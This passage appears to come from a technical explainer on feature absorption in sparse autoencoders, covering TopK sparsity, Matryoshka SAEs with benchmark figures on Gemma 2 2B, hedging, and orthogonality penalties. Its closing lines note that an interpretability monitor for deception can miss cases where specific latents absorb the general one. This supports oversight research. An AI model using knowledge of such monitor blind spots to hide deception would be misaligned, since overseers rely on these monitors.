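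In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, raising k also made latents less stable across runs, so the k that gives the purest latents may not give the most reproducible ones.

Choosing k well doesn't fully solve absorption. Once k is large enough for the separate atoms to fit the data exactly, TopK no longer favors the composed atoms, but it doesn't favor the separate ones either. An L1 penalty favors composed atoms at any strength above zero.

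### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE penalizes absorption directly. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) order the latents and require each of several initial segments of the list to reconstruct the activation on its own. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors from, for example, the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary.

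To see how this blocks the reverse shear, suppose the inner segment contains only the parent's latent and the activation is d₁ + d₂. With the separate code, the inner segment reconstructs d₁ and leaves a squared error of 1. With the absorbed code, the parent's latent is off, so the squared error is 2. The extra error of 1 is larger than the L1 saving of 0.59λ unless λ is above about 1.7.

Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents and five segments on Gemma 2 2B. With 40 active latents on average, it compared with a BatchTopK SAE as follows:

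| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

In another pair of SAEs, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka atoms and 55% in the BatchTopK atoms, so the Matryoshka atoms shared fewer parts. The Matryoshka SAE was also better at removing one concept without affecting others, but it took about 50% longer to train. On a model trained to play chess, where the true state of the board is known, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage and did slightly worse when many latents were active.

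The inner segments are small SAEs, so they hedge. In the two-feature example, the inner segment can reduce its error further by tilting the parent's atom toward the child. Chanin and colleagues point out in the hedging paper that absorption adds a negative amount of the child to the parent's encoder weights, while hedging adds a positive amount. They give the inner segments a smaller weight in the loss so that the two effects partly cancel.

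In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly correct latents. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used five segments and multiplied the weight by a constant at each step inward. A constant of about 0.75 did better than an ordinary or an equally weighted Matryoshka SAE on feature splitting, simple classifiers and one of two tests of concept removal. Larger weights did better on the other removal test, and they could not explain the difference. Hedging and absorption also vary between features, so a single weight can't cancel them for every parent.

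Nested training doesn't address uniqueness. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training doesn't guarantee that the same useful features reappear across runs or sparsity levels.

### Orthogonality penalties

Another remedy is to penalize overlap between atoms, since the composed atoms d₁ and (d₁ + d₂)/√2 have a cosine similarity of 0.71, while the separate ones are orthogonal. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the sum of squared inner products between different atoms to the loss of a TopK SAE. In the example, this penalty is ½ for the composed pair and 0 for the separate pair.

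The penalty doesn't depend on how often the features occur, but the reduction in L1 loss from absorption does. The penalty is therefore most effective against the absorption of a parent by rare children. But the benefit of representing a rare feature accurately also depends on its frequency, so the penalty can distort the atom of a rare feature that really overlaps with others. *C²R* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalizes the decoder uniformly. It instead penalizes latents according to their activations, to protect rare features. It reports further improvement from combining the two methods.

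*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a different penalty, which makes each latent's encoder weights orthogonal to the atoms of other latents. The penalty is meant to prevent duplicate latents, such as several for "dog". It would not prevent absorption, because the absorbed solution's encoder weights, d₁ − d₂ and √2·d₂, are each already orthogonal to the other latent's atom.

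As *Tree SAE* (2026) describes, the usual measure of composition is each atom's highest cosine similarity with any other atom, averaged over the dictionary. An orthogonality penalty lowers this average directly, whether or not the atoms become more accurate. Absorption tests and interventions on the network give better evidence of whether these methods work.

### When the combination is the right unit

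So far we have assumed that the network represents the parent and child as separate features. As with antipodal pairs, we can't confirm this from the activations. If the network instead had two mutually exclusive features whose directions were 45 degrees apart, the same activations d₁ and d₁ + d₂ would occur, and the composed dictionary would be correct.

In an online discussion of whether SAEs should recover the features behind their training data, a commenter told Anders that one such result "seems like a success of the SAE". Anders replied that it is a failure if the goal is to find the known underlying features, since researchers use SAEs to look for the "true" features of language. Both positions are reasonable. A composed latent describes the data well, but whether it also describes the network well depends on what later layers do with it.

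For "short", the evidence favors a separate parent. The latent's effect on spelling depended on its S component, so the model appears to use the same direction for "short" as for other words starting with S. Some other computation could still use "short" as a whole.

A more general test is to add d₁, d₂ and d₁ + d₂ separately to an activation and compare their effects on a later layer. If the effect of d₁ + d₂ is close to the sum of the other two effects, two features are enough to explain it. If a later neuron responds only when both are present, as a red triangle detector would, the network uses the combination as a feature in its own right. The network may also use both the separate features and their combination, in which case a dictionary with latents for "red", "triangle" and "red triangle" would be justified even though reconstruction does not need all three.

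Researchers can often recover the parent without retraining. If the shear is known, the parent's original coefficient is z₁ = z₁′ + εz₂′, where z₂′ is the child's coefficient before rescaling its atom. A monitor for a general property such as deception should therefore include the specific latents that may have absorbed it, because the general latent may not activate when they do.
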